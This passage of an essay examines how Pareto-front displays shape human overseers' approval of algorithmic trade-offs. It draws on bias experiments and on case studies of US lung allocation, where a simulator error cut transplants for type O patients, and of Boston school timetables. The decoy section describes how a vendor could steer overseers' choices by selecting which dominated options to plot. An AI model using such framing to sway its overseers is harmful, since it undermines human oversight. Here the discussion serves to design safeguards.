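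The change of mind is not always a mistake. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy any rainforest can follow that rule only if one of the plans leaves the forest alone. If both plans break the rule, they can reasonably choose the one that feeds more families. This defence is weaker for the life-support study, because a doctor has a duty to each patient, and failing one child does not make it acceptable to fail another. Some participants would probably reverse that choice after reflection, though nobody asked them whether they would.

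The last row of the table comes from a study of 396 people, 76.2% of whom said that cutting down rainforest trees was unacceptable however great the benefits. Yet 42.0% of these people chose to destroy an acre for four more water-treatment plants, even though the other plan left the forest intact. When both plans destroyed some forest, that share rose to 67.1%. Among people without this protected value, the choice of plans offered made no significant difference (68.4% and 74.0%). Baron and Leshner had already found that "never" is often an overstatement, and in this study whether people kept to it depended partly on which other options they saw.

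### Whether to plot a "do nothing" point

Each of the hospital's rules A to E leaves an access gap of at least two points, so an overseer who thinks any inequality is wrong cannot avoid it by choosing among them. If the results above carry over, this overseer may therefore be fairly willing to accept B's six-point gap to save more lives.

Suppose the vendor adds rule G, which saves 70 lives a year and is the only rule that leaves no gap between the two groups. The same overseer may now switch from B to G for that reason, although G saves 26 fewer lives a year. Leaving G out encouraged compromise, but including it may encourage an overseer to accept a very large loss of life to avoid a small inequality. If G is feasible, it still belongs on the chart, with the 26-life difference stated next to it, because an overseer who would choose G on reflection can't do so if the vendor has left it off.

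A point that represents keeping the present rule can look harmless when it is not. In the trolley study, eleven people were in the trolley's path and participants could save five at most, so somebody would die whatever they did. When participants could refuse to push anyone, only 25.5% would push one person to save three. When they had to push either one person to save three or two people to save five, 38.6% chose to push two, even though the second death saved only two more people. (The 59.3% figure comes from a version in which pushing one person saved only two.) Participants were trying to avoid killing somebody themselves, as well as to avoid a death.

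An overseer whose hospital already uses rule D might feel the same about keeping it, because they did not choose D and may not feel responsible for the patients B would have saved. Labelling D "no change" would encourage that feeling. A label such as "approve rule D for another year: 91 lives, 8-point gap" might weaken it, though that is a guess.

Berman and Kupor also suggest that people group harms that happen close together, so someone might resist a second harm if it came a month after the first but accept it if it came moments after. If so, two changes that each widen the gap in access may meet less resistance if a vendor proposes them together than if it proposes them a year apart.

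### How a dominated point can sway a choice

Suppose an overseer is torn between rule A, which saves more lives, and rule B, which leaves a narrower gap. Adding rule D, which is worse than B on both counts, should make no difference. But D is worse than A only on lives, so adding it may tip the overseer towards B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. People choose an option more often when a similar but inferior one, known as a decoy, is also available.

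*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models mathematically how a decoy changes the ranking of the other options. A simplified version, applied to the hospital's rules, counts how many rivals each rule beats on each value. With only A and B available, A wins on lives and B wins on the gap, so they tie at one win each. When D is added, A beats both B and D on lives but neither on the gap, for two wins. B beats D on lives and both A and D on the gap, for three wins. B now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and the overseer still cares about the same two values.

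The decoy effect may also arise because people want a reason they can give others. Someone who cannot decide between A and B may choose B because it clearly beats the decoy. Overseers who expect to justify their choice might therefore be more susceptible to the effect. Alternatively, the decoy may make the value on which B is strong seem more important.

Most experiments on the attraction effect presented options as tables of numbers, and researchers disputed whether it occurred in other formats. In one study of gambles, a decoy nearly doubled the share of people choosing its neighbour when the odds were in a table, but had no effect when pie charts showed the odds. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) tested scatterplots, which place each option as a dot according to its two values. A Pareto front plotted with its dominated options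 is such a chart. The first experiment, with three options, partly reproduced the effect with a table and found similar effects with a scatterplot. In the second, the bias persisted with about 20 dots. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also describes the effect as large when people see options as numbers or graphs of numbers.

Tipping an overseer towards B does no harm if they think A and B are equally good. But a vendor could influence approvals across many hospitals by choosing which decoys to plot, without misstating a number or changing a weight. For example, plotting a rule that saved 98 lives with a 13-point gap would make A look better, because A beats that rule on both values while B beats it only on the gap.

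Warning overseers about the attraction effect is unlikely to be enough. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2019) notes that teaching people about their biases has had little lasting success, and tests changes to the chart instead. Highlighting the best options weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The effect fell sharply when participants deleted dots that were worse than a nearby dot.

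The hospital could copy the second method, provided the overseer deletes D. If the software removed D beforehand, an overseer whose hospital was using D would never find out that better rules existed. An overseer who has to delete D sees why it is inferior and then chooses among the remaining rules.

### Whether these biases matter in practice

Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* that researchers have made too much of cognitive biases. They reviewed 112 papers on bias and data visualisation and classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement, only three as balanced and none as wholly positive. They think mental shortcuts often work well in the settings where people developed them, and that laboratory tasks make them look worse by removing the context people normally use.

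Their example is the International Space Station's mission control team. Its flight controllers sit in front of four to six screens of charts, but they check what they see against procedures and their knowledge of the station's systems, and with one another. Baigelenov and colleagues think one misleading chart would be very unlikely to cause an error there. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat speculative and not an empirical test.

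The review shows the tone of the research but doesn't establish the size of the biases. A flight controller who misreads a chart of cabin pressure will soon see other readings that conflict with it, but an overseer who picks A because of a well-placed decoy gets no such correction, since A really does save 100 lives and leave a 12-point gap. Any mistake would be in how the overseer weighed the lives against the gap, which no instrument measures. The best substitute for the controllers' cross-checking might be to have two overseers choose separately, from charts with different dominated options, and then compare their answers.

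### A display of errors in predicting crime

Some US courts use software to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. The software can flag people who would not reoffend or clear people who would. Yu, Yuan and colleagues built an interface that let people explore the trade-off between these two errors (*Keeping Designers in the Loop*, 2020). People could also explore the trade-off between total errors and disparity. Disparity was the larger of two differences between groups, one in the number of people wrongly flagged and the other in the number wrongly cleared.

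The models came from real records of 3,000 defendants, half Black and half white. Reducing the disparity between the two groups from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each point of disparity removed. One version of the interface showed each defendant as a coloured dot in a grid, and the other gave the same information as text.

Yu and colleagues recruited 301 people online and analysed the answers of 286. Of these, 93 used the dots, 86 used the text and 107 had no interface. All answered four questions about basic concepts and two about trade-offs, and rated their own understanding.

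| | No interface | Dots | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on basic concepts | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Correct on trade-offs | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Own rating of understanding | 5.26 | 5.47 | 5.50 |

Both the text interface and the more elaborate graphic significantly improved answers about trade-offs, and the difference between them was not significant. Text did at least as well as the graphic, so a hospital could describe its trade-offs in written minutes.

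The trade-off scores are based on only two questions, and people with an interface could consult it as they answered, so the improvement may partly come from looking up answers. That matters less for overseers, who would also have the display in front of them. The last row shows that people without an interface rated their understanding almost as highly as everyone else did, even though they got most of the trade-off questions wrong, so a hospital would learn little by asking its overseers whether they understood the front.

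After using an interface, 22.3% of people trusted the algorithm's predictions more and 25.1% trusted them less. Among people who answered the questions without an interface, 30% also changed how much they trusted the predictions, so the display caused only part of the change.

Participants' reasons show how the same facts can raise or lower trust. One participant thought an accuracy of around 70% was fairly good, while another thought the error rate was large. A third became suspicious on learning that someone could adjust the settings to get almost any result. That suspicion is sensible, because the settings do change who the software flags. The experiment did not measure how much trust the algorithm deserved, so we can't tell whether a rise or fall in trust was an improvement or a failure.

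Yu and colleagues also interviewed six people with extensive experience of criminal justice. All six answered the comprehension questions correctly and thought the interface was useful for making trade-offs visible. One pointed out that it could not settle the moral questions it raised. Another found it easier to imagine the public learning from the tool than policymakers using it.

### The middle of the front and its ends

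People may also choose an option more often when it lies between two others, which consumer researchers call the compromise effect. If this effect applies to Pareto fronts, an overseer might choose B mainly because A and C look extreme. Extending the front at one end could then change the choice. With rule G added, C would no longer be the most extreme option on equal access and might look like the moderate choice.

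Yu's experiment offers some mixed evidence on whether people favor a model because it sits in the middle. When participants traded off wrongly flagging people against wrongly clearing them, 29.4% picked the middle model. But that model also made the fewest total errors, so they may have picked it for its accuracy instead of its position. Among the rest, more preferred to wrongly clear fewer people than to wrongly flag fewer.

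When they traded total errors against disparity, 21.8% chose the model with the least disparity and 16.8% the one with the fewest errors. Almost two in five chose one end of the front, which is evidence against a strong, universal tendency to choose the middle. Some may have thought that equal treatment, or accuracy, should not be compromised at all.

Participants generally said the interface helped them find a model that represented their values, with average ratings of 5.54 for the dots and 5.64 for the text on a seven-point scale. They may be right, but the study did not measure those values separately. People who saw the same front still disagreed. Yu and colleagues suggest combining their preferences through discussion or a vote, such as a Borda count, where each person ranks the options and higher ranks earn more points. A Borda count also depends on which options are included, since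 adding rule D would give B an extra point over A from anyone who ranked the three rules B, D, A.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) comes closest to measuring calibrated approval. Participants judged a robot's planned route for delivering a package inside a building. A good route was quick, avoided collisions and stayed out of private areas. The researchers gave each participant a price list for these three goals, such as $1 for each second of travel, and asked whether the route was the best available at those prices. About half the time it was, and otherwise the robot had planned with different priorities.

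Everyone saw the route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half the participants also saw one to three alternatives. For each alternative, the software stated what it would improve, what it would make worse and that the robot had judged the improvement not worth the loss. For example, an alternative might be five minutes faster but have 0.4 more expected collisions.

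The researchers analysed 297 answers from 99 people. Seeing the alternatives made the odds of a correct answer 3.8 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often. The fitted model implies the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Route only | Route and alternatives |
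|---|---|---|
| The route fits the assigned priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The route does not fit them | 44% | 75% |

When participants saw no alternatives, a typical participant approved unsuitable routes more often than they rejected them. From the plan's figures alone, they had little reason to suspect that another route would suit them better. An overseer who sees only that rule A saves 100 lives and leaves a 12-point gap is in much the same position. Seeing alternatives helped people both accept suitable plans and reject unsuitable ones, so it did not simply make them more trusting or more suspicious.

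The alternatives also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. A combined score from −4 to 4, which went up with confidence in right answers and down with confidence in wrong ones, improved by 1.72. People made many more mistakes when the route did not fit the priorities, but their confidence did not depend on the fit, so it was a poor sign of whether they had caught a bad plan.

The software's search method would also help with the hospital's front. For each goal, it looks for the best plan that improves that goal by at least a chosen amount. If the hospital proposed rule C and the software looked for the smallest gap among rules that save at least two more lives, it would offer E, which no weight selects. The overseer would see what E gains and loses without studying the whole chart.

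The main limitation is that participants did not use their own values. They had a price list, so they could check a route by arithmetic, with a calculator if they wanted. Overseers are sometimes in that position, for instance if the hospital's board has already decided that one point of gap is worth one life. But the experiment doesn't show that seeing alternatives helps people decide what a life or a point of gap is worth. Participants also saw accurate alternatives. A vendor who compared its plan only with poor alternatives might produce the same confidence without justification.

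### Advice when neither option is better

Many AI systems display the options on the front and recommend one of them. *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) tested the effects of such recommendations on 90 people who had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics. Each participant made 30 choices between two designs for a bracket that supports a jet engine. In one experiment, the brackets differed in weight and in how far they bent under load. In the other, they also differed in manufacturing time. A simulated AI suggested one bracket in each pair.

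In some pairs, the two brackets were about equally good overall but had different strengths, and the AI's suggestion was arbitrary. With two goals, participants followed it a median of 78% of the time. They followed it most when the brackets differed greatly on both goals, which made the trade-off hard to assess. With three goals, the medians were about 45%, no different from chance.

In these pairs, as in the choice between A and B, the overseer's values should decide. The result with two goals suggests that overseers may let the software decide instead when they find the comparison hard. A hospital could guard against this by asking for the overseer's choice before showing the vendor's recommendation.

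Adding a third goal may have changed how people chose, since many of them described ranking the goals by importance. However, the two experiments took place two years apart with different participants, and these differences could also explain the result.

In the other pairs, the researchers counted one bracket as better, and the AI suggested it 71% of the time. Participants followed the AI in only 57% of these pairs when there were two goals and 62% when there were three. They chose the better bracket about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the AI suggested it. Nandy and colleagues conclude that participants ignored too much good advice.

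That conclusion depends on how they defined "better". They found the designs on the Pareto front, removed them, found the front among the rest, and so on. A design from an earlier front counted as better than any design from a later one, even one it did not dominate. By this method, the hospital's rule A is better than D, because A is on the first front and D is on the second. But D has a narrower gap than A, and if these were the only two options, an overseer who valued narrowing the gap by one point at more than 2.25 lives would be right to prefer D.

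Participants had similar reasons for disagreeing. Some prioritised strength because the bracket would fly on an aircraft, whereas the simulated AI treated all the goals equally. Nandy and colleagues accept that low scores sometimes reflected different priorities rather than poor judgement. The figures for ignored advice therefore partly measure disagreement about values, and some answers counted as wrong were correct by the standard of calibrated approval.

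About half the people in the second experiment also saw an example of a similar design that the AI would have suggested. The example had no detectable effect on their choices, and they were split on whether it helped (15 said yes and 14 said no). It may have made so little difference because it did not directly show what they would give up by taking the advice, whereas the robot's explanations had listed what each alternative would gain and lose. However, the tasks also differed in many other ways.

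### Choosing from descriptions

People may not need a chart to make sensible choices. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how to build a model that predicts whether someone in the US has public health insurance. Most of the 517 participants came through a website for music experiments. They read short descriptions of the trade-offs and answered questions such as whether the model should use race and sex, and whether it should be simple or complex. The design options allowed 16,352 combinations.

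The researchers then built all of these models and measured their performance and fairness. The most popular combination was to keep people of every racial group in the data and use all the available information and the more complex model. This combination was very close to the Pareto front, although the participants had not seen it.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that participants had worked out the trade-offs. Discarding little information may tend to produce a good model whether or not anyone has thought about fairness. Few models beat one near the front on both counts, but that doesn't show that its particular trade-off suits the public's values. Participants split almost evenly on which of two kinds of error to compare between groups, one of the hardest questions.

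Majority choices also need some scrutiny. About half of the participants chose the same one of 511 possible sets of racial groups, but the second most popular choice was to use data only from people who identify as white. Many participants skipped questions, though for each description, fewer than 10% said they didn't understand it. A study that randomly assigned people to read the descriptions or see the front could show whether the front adds anything.

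### What the choices meant to the people making them

The experiments with algorithms measured different things, and the values involved varied in how close they were to sacred ones. None gave participants real authority over a system.

| Experiment | What it measured | Values at stake | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Understanding, choice of model, trust | Liberty, public safety and racial equality | Online workers; six experts in interviews |
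| Sukkerd and colleagues | Correct approval under assigned priorities, confidence | Time, collisions and intrusion | Online workers |
| Nandy and colleagues | Use of advice, agreement with a technical ranking | Strength, weight and manufacturing time | Mostly engineering students |
| Simson and colleagues | Choice of model, compared afterwards with the front | Racial fairness, privacy and accuracy | Visitors to a website |

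The clearest improvement in approval decisions therefore comes from a routine trade-off about delivering packages. Many people would regard the values in Yu's experiment as sacred, but the researchers did not ask whether participants saw them that way. They also measured understanding and trust instead of whether people approved the right model.

Participants in Yu's experiment who explained their loss of trust mentioned the error rate and how easily someone could change the results. None of the participants quoted in the paper objected to weighing liberty against safety. That is slight evidence that a display can present such a trade-off without provoking the reaction people had to Robert, the hospital administrator who agonised over a child's transplant. But Yu and colleagues quote only a few people and did not measure moral outrage. Their participants were also judging software and choosing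 settings for themselves, rather than judging an official who had studied the same front and decided how many people it was acceptable to jail by mistake.

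## Lung allocation in the United States, where a displayed trade-off rested on an error

The participants in those experiments had no authority over a real system, but the volunteers who redesigned lung allocation in the United States did. From 2019 to 2021, a committee of clinicians and patients used trade-off displays to choose the rule that ranks everyone in the country waiting for a lung. They openly weighed deaths against travel, but the rule they approved reduced transplants for people with type O blood, a group they had meant to help. A model behind the displays was wrong, as in the hospital example, where somebody had miscounted rule B's gap in access.

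The committee belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the country's allocation rules under a federal contract. Its old rules offered lungs first to compatible patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so someone 248 miles away could get a lung ahead of a higher-priority patient 252 miles away (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*).

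The new rule has no such boundary. Each time a lung becomes available, software scores every compatible patient on six attributes and ranks the patients by a weighted sum of those scores, called the composite allocation score. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, lists the weights at launch:

| Attribute | What earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
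| Post-transplant outcome | High expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Pediatric status | Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Biological disadvantage | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors (5 each) | 15 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor and cheap to reach | 10 |
| Prior living donor | Having donated an organ | 5 |

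### From target outcomes to weights

OPTN committees had usually picked weights, simulated the results and picked new weights if they disliked the results. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe a dashboard where users instead started by setting targets for outcomes such as deaths, travel distance and children's transplant rate. Within seconds, the software returned six weights. If no weights could meet every target, it returned those with the smallest total shortfall.

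In the paper's example, a user asks for the fewest deaths, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. The software predicts 932 deaths, compared with 1,077 under the old rules. This run only illustrates the dashboard and is not a forecast for the rule the committee adopted.

The calculation behind the dashboard starts with a simulator, which replays the waiting list of 2009 to 2011 under any set of weights. It is too slow to run for every request, so the team simulates a sample of random weights and fits a simple formula to each outcome. For deaths, the formula is

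deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ

where w₁ to w₆ are the weights, and β₁ to β₆ and γ are the numbers that best reproduce the simulator's results. An optimiser then uses these formulas to find the weights with the fewest deaths within the user's limits. Changing one limit step by step, for example on distance, traces out a front.

The optimiser uses the formulas without running the simulator. Any fault in the simulator carries over to the formulas and to every curve on the dashboard.

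### Choosing 10% for distance

In one analysis, the team plotted deaths on the waiting list against the median distance lungs travelled. At each distance, the optimiser minimised deaths without widening the differences in transplant rates between ages, sexes, heights or blood groups. Even at the old distance, it found rules with over 100 fewer deaths a year. The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10%, and the committee chose 10%. Below that weight, lungs travelled further but few additional patients survived, and above it deaths rose quickly.

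A weight taken from a point on the trade-off curve should be used with the other five weights from that point, but the committee took some of those from other sources. According to Valapour and colleagues, the 15% weight for biology came from separate studies of preferences. The adopted rule may therefore lie some distance from the curve used to justify its 10% weight.

The committee also asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, to simulate six sets of weights using data from more recent patients. Wey, Miller and colleagues (2021) ran each set ten times in *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant*. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets, for the old rules and for the three sets that weighted urgency and post-transplant survival equally.

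| Weight on placement efficiency | Waiting-list deaths in two years | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 (419–449) | 195 (191–198) |
| 10% (adopted) | 260 (251–270) | 353 (343–361) |
| 15% | 269 (253–284) | 283 (273–290) |
| 20% | 280 (269–293) | 236 (223–246) |

The prediction for the adopted rule was therefore 353 nautical miles. Choosing 10% over 15% prevented nine deaths in two years and added 70 miles to the median journey. But the ranges for deaths overlap, and Wey and colleagues generally treat overlapping results as similar. These figures don't clearly show the steep rise in deaths above 10% that appears on the dashboard's curve, though the two analyses used different patients and combinations of weights.

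The committee also knowingly accepted more simulated deaths on the waiting list. Giving urgency twice the weight of post-transplant survival would have cut these deaths from 260 to 231, but members preferred equal weights, which sent more lungs to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. The published accounts of this tragic trade-off mention no outrage or evasion. Papalexopoulos and colleagues describe the discussion as civil and evidence-based, although they helped to build the tool and did not measure members' reactions.

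### Five per cent that meant half a point

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any blood type can accept type O lungs. Without some extra priority for type O patients, many of the only lungs they can use go to patients with other blood types.

To see how much priority to give blood type, the dashboard team generated 10,000 random sets of weights and predicted each blood group's transplant rate under each set. More weight on biological disadvantage helped type O patients, but too much widened the differences between groups. The committee used this analysis to help justify giving blood type a low weight of 5%.

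In practice, type O patients got far less than 5 points. The committee had put blood type, antibodies and height on the same steep scale, to favour people who could accept almost no donor. If p is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, the published points follow the formula

points = 5 × (100^p − 1) ÷ 99

Type O patients, with p at about 0.5, got 0.455 points out of 100, and type A patients got 0.0455. As with a slider, the weight was hard to interpret without knowing the scale it applied to.

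Swanner reports that the committee considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because the registry's simulations predicted that type O patients would get transplants faster under all six sets of weights, so giving them extra points seemed likely to be unfair to other patients. But members added the number of transplants for each blood type to the plan for monitoring the new rule.

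### What happened after the launch

The rule took effect on 9 March 2023. In the next three months, 276 type O patients received transplants, down from 308 in the three months before the rule, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list in both periods, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. Median distance rose from 193 to 344 nautical miles, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung Continuous Distribution*.

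In July, registry staff found that the prediction had failed because their simulator allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The predicted gain for type O patients therefore depended on transplants that no surgeon would perform. OPTN's board approved a correction on 22 September, and it took effect on 27 September.

The new rule also seemed to bring benefits. Weiss and Weibel (2023), in *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report*, count 11.2% more lung-alone transplants (those without another organ) than in the six months before the launch. The next table shows their figures beside the registry's predictions. The simulated totals cover two years, and the observed deaths include patients who became too sick for a transplant.

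| Outcome | Simulated, old rules | Simulated, new rule | Six months before launch | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 | 195 | 353 |
| Transplants | 5,056 | 5,064 | 1,387 | 1,543 |
| Waiting-list deaths | 435 | 260 | 111 | 82 |
| Type O share of recipients | 45.6% | about 51% | 46.6% | 38.9% |

The simulator predicted the distance exactly but was badly wrong about blood type, so anyone who had checked distance first would have gained confidence in a faulty model.

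It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from the new rule. The simulation predicted almost no change in the number of transplants, so some of the 11.2% increase may reflect a better supply of usable lungs. Removals for death or severe illness fell from 52 in the last three months under the old rules to 30 in the first three months under the new one, then returned to 52 in the next three.

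### Where the error sat

The fault was in the version of the simulator that the registry used in 2021. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale* confirms that the software matching real donors with patients screened blood types correctly.

The dashboard used an older version of the simulator, from 2015, and it is unclear whether that version had the same fault. Swanner writes that when the dashboard team helped to design the correction, it used the 2015 version "with adjustments to correct the blood type issue identified in the 2021 version". This could mean that the older simulator had the same fault, or that the team updated it to resemble the newer one and left the fault out, so the dashboard's curves may have been sound. The error certainly reached the committee through the registry's charts, from which members concluded that type O patients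 needed no more help.

The committee made a mistake, by the standard of calibrated approval, when it approved the blood type points. It wanted to improve access for type O patients, but the rule worsened it. The members were willing to weigh lives against logistics, and they read the charts correctly, but the charts showed false predictions, which a clearer display would not have fixed.

### What the correction changed

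The correction kept the 5% weight and replaced the scale. Type O patients now got the full 5 points, type B patients 2.24 and type A patients 0.30. The committee chose this scale from a shortlist of six, partly because a more generous one would have raised the estimated median distance to 467 nautical miles instead of 409. This time the committee could also see how each proposed scale would reorder real patients, because the registry had applied the scales to patient lists from the months since the launch.

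The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) supported a correction but feared that 5 points might be too many. ISHLT (2023) warned that patients with other blood types might almost never receive type O lungs. It also objected to a comment period of only 14 days.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared about six months before the correction with about six months after it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). Type O patients still had the lowest rate of any blood group, so the correction does not seem to have gone too far. The advantage of tall patients over short ones also shrank, although nobody had changed the points for height, because changing one part of a composite score affects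 the influence of the others.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from the start. By late September, about 58 more type O patients and about 58 fewer type A and B patients would have received transplants. Waiting-list deaths would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among type A and B patients. They call this analysis exploratory, and it assumes the same total number of transplants.

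On these estimates, the fault did not raise the total number of deaths on the waiting list. But because of it, the committee could not see that it was choosing between groups of patients, and it could make that choice deliberately only after someone found the fault. Counting only deaths on the waiting list also leaves out some of the harm, since type O patients were sicker than others by the time they got their transplants.

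The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports two estimates of how many patients missed out, an official figure of roughly 35 for the first three months and a University of Colorado estimate of 138.

### A narrow range around a wrong number

Wey and colleagues warn that the ranges in their tables look like confidence intervals but are not. Each range shows only how much the results varied across ten runs with the same patients and donors. All ten runs treated blood type as if it did not matter. Across the six sets of weights, the predicted share of type O recipients ran from 51.1% to 51.4%, but the actual share over six months was 38.9%. More runs would have made the predictions more precise without correcting this error.

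Comparing models gives a better idea of the uncertainty. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, a paper on the method behind the dashboard, projects that the adopted rule would cut deaths on the waiting list by about 20%, while the registry's simulation predicted 40%. A chart with both predictions would have made the benefit look much less certain than a range of 251 to 270 deaths did. It might still not have revealed the blood type fault if both simulators had it.

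Simple arithmetic could have raised suspicion before the launch. The figures that the designers used to set the blood type points showed that 50% of lung donors in 2019 were type O. Even if every type O lung had gone to a type O patient, these patients would have received only about half of all transplants, but in the simulation they received 51%. This doesn't prove there was an error, because the simulation also covered 2018 and some donors provide lungs for two people. The most direct test would have been to count simulated transplants between incompatible blood types, which should be close to zero.

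Testing the simulator against the old rules would probably not have revealed the error. Under those rules, it estimated that 45.6% of recipients would be type O, very close to the real figure. The old rules generally put patients with the donor's own blood type first, so the simulator may have had few chances to make impossible matches. An overseer should therefore ask for tests under the proposed rule, including extreme weights, as well as a comparison with past data.

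### How soon monitoring could have caught it

Monitoring revealed the error because the committee had decided before the launch to count transplants by blood type. If the report had covered only total transplants and deaths, the new system would have looked like a success. Even so, the faulty points applied for more than six months.

A preset alarm might have shortened that delay. There were about 260 transplants a month after the launch, enough to estimate the type O share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the share was already near 35% in the first month, it was about 16 points below the prediction, far more than chance would explain. OPTN told the surgeons who criticised it that the data needed time to settle. That is reasonable for the first weeks, when a new rule is being applied to patients already on the waiting list, and for deaths, which ranged from 5 to 20 a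 month. It is less convincing for a gap this large in transplants, which are much more common.

When a hospital approves a rule, it could record the expected range for each outcome and the size of error that would trigger a review. It should do this for each group the rule is supposed to help, and name someone with the authority to suspend the rule.

People who find an error also need to explain it. According to the Chicago Tribune, the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that OPTN had left the error "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of its six-month report. OPTN refused to release its analysis of the causes, arguing that confidentiality encourages candour. OPTN could keep individual staff members' statements confidential and still publish which tests the simulator had passed and which test would have caught the error. Designers of other allocation systems could then run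 that test on their own models.

### Kidneys, and a new weight for distance

A similar tool for kidneys, described in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025), cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The researchers simulated 50,000 policies. At the old speed, simulating one year for each would have taken a single computer about 34 years. They also built a website where committee members could explore the results and run the optimiser, and highlighted four policies that balance the goals differently.

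The faster program uses the same model as the old one, so any fault in that model would affect all 50,000 results. But its speed makes it practical to try extreme weights and altered assumptions before approving anything. The tool has not yet led to a new national rule. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), work on the new kidney system paused in July 2025, and it was not among the committee's priority projects that November.

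In November 2025, the OPTN board decided to change the lung rule again, raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reducing the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* cites federal analyses that linked the 2023 rule to a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which organs bypass patients higher on the list. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups protested that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that modelling showed it would raise mortality on the waiting list. The change took effect in May 2026 as an emergency action, before public comment.

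The curve that led the committee to choose 10% plotted deaths against distance and left out how often hospitals and organ agencies followed the ranking. Weiss and Weibel had already found a sign of strain in 2023, when the median list position of the patient who finally accepted a lung went from 8th to 15th. A board that cares about compliance could reasonably reopen the choice, but it would need a display that shows compliance, as well as evidence that changing the weight improves compliance. RT Magazine reports a study in which patients with type O blood lost more priority under policies that emphasise distance, so their share of transplants is again one of the first figures to watch.

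## School timetables in Boston and San Francisco, and who saw the trade-offs

The lung committee saw its trade-offs while it was still choosing a rule. Boston officials could also see theirs before choosing a new school timetable in 2017, but families saw only a list of new start times. The superintendent withdrew the list after two weeks of protest. Two of the researchers behind it later helped San Francisco change its start times, and the city was still using the new times in 2025–26. They credit a tool that let officials explore thousands of possible timetables. But San Francisco also changed the times at fewer schools and by smaller amounts, which may matter more than the tool.

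### What Boston's officials could see

One bus can serve three schools if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Staggered start times therefore reduce the number of buses a district needs, which matters in Boston, where transport takes over 10% of a $1 billion school budget. The district had hardly changed its start times since 1990.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe several problems with the school timetables. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although changes in the body clock at puberty keep teenagers from falling asleep early. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00. Elementary schools also tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods (the correlation between start time and household income was 0.78), and disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

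After a consultation that began in 2016, the district settled on four aims. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary students to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs students, and bus savings it could spend in classrooms. It also wanted to pursue all four fairly. The researchers, then at MIT, combined the aims into a weighted sum, similar to the hospital's score but with more terms, and explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district.

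One curve plotted the number of buses against a satisfaction score from a survey of families and staff. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Bertsimas and colleagues call the curve a "paradigm shift" because the district had never been able to quantify such trade-offs before. Officials also learned that some goals that seemed to conflict did not, since the district could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost.

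The district picked a schedule labelled "Optimal". It cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms.

None of the four aims was to limit how far a school's times would move. On those aims alone, the old timetable looked close to dominated. But if avoiding disruption counts as a value, the old timetable is always on the Pareto front, because no new one can disrupt families less.

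### From approval to withdrawal in 16 days

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the aims as policy. The district published the new times the next day. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools (84%) would change their times. WBUR also reported, in a story that the Dorchester Reporter ran as *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier, most of them elementary or K-8 (kindergarten to eighth grade), and five would open at least two hours later.

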